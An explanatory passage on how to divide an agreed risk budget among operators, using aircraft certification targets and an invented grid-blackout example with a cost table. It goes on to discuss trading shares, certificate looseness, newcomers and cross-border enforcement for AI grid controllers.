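Once people have agreed on a limit for the total risk, somebody has to divide it among the sources of risk. Aircraft certification is a well-known example. Regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that about 100 different system failures could destroy an airliner, and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion flight hours. An engineer working on the flaps can meet this target without knowing the risk from the engines.

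Equal shares are simple but can be expensive. In an invented example, three operators on a connected grid are allowed a combined probability of at most $12\times10^{-5}$ a year of causing a major blackout. A blackout cuts off all the customers of the operator that caused it. Lowering the risk is cheapest for operator A, which has modern equipment. Reaching a risk of $p\times10^{-5}$ costs A £$6/p$ million a year, B £$24/p$ million and C £$54/p$ million.

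| Rule for dividing the budget | A: 6m customers | B: 4m customers | C: 2m customers | Total yearly cost | Customers cut off per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to customers | 6 | 4 | 2 | £34m | 560 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | £21m | 480 |
| Lowest total cost | 2 | 4 | 6 | £18m | 400 |
| Lowest cost, no share above 5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5 | £18.5m | 427 |

Dividing the budget in proportion to customers, which may seem fair, is the worst rule here on both counts. It allows the most blackouts where a blackout affects the most people, and requires the greatest improvement from the operator with the oldest equipment. The lowest-cost rule does best on both counts, but it leaves each of C's customers with three times the risk that A's customers face, only because C's equipment is old. Capping the share protects C's customers somewhat and costs only £0.5m more. Calculation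 can't determine how much money that protection is worth, so the operators' customers or their governments have to decide.

A regulator could also hand out equal shares and let operators trade them, as some governments do with permits for carbon emissions. A would sell part of its share to C, since A can reduce its risk for much less money than C can. If trading worked well, the operators would reach the lowest-cost division without the regulator needing to know anyone's costs. But C's customers, who would bear the additional risk, would have no part in the sale.

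Certificates make such a budget easier to enforce because a regulator can add up the proved upper limits, as with the substation and the feeder. But a loose model leaves less of the budget for others. If a controller's true risk is $3\times10^{-5}$ but the lowest limit provable with the shared model is $8\times10^{-5}$, the operator uses two thirds of the budget in the example while needing only a quarter. Tightening the model would free the difference.

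New deployments are harder to accommodate. If the regulator divides the whole budget among the existing operators, nothing is left for newcomers. If it reduces everyone's share whenever someone joins, certificates that were sufficient last year may no longer be, even though the controllers haven't changed. The regulator could keep part of the budget in reserve or let shares expire after a few years. The aviation targets avoid this problem because they limit risk per flight hour rather than in total, but the expected number of accidents then doubles when airlines fly twice as much. A per-hour target is harder to justify for AI controllers, because operators can copy them at almost no cost.

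For a grid that crosses borders, governments would have to agree on both the total risk budget and how to divide it. ARIA's 2024 call anticipates something like this, describing the programme's eventual role as a platform where many parties can check that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. Checking certificates would not be enough to enforce a budget, however, because each certificate covers one deployment and does not count the others. An operator given one share could secretly run ten copies of its controller at ten sites and show a valid certificate at each.
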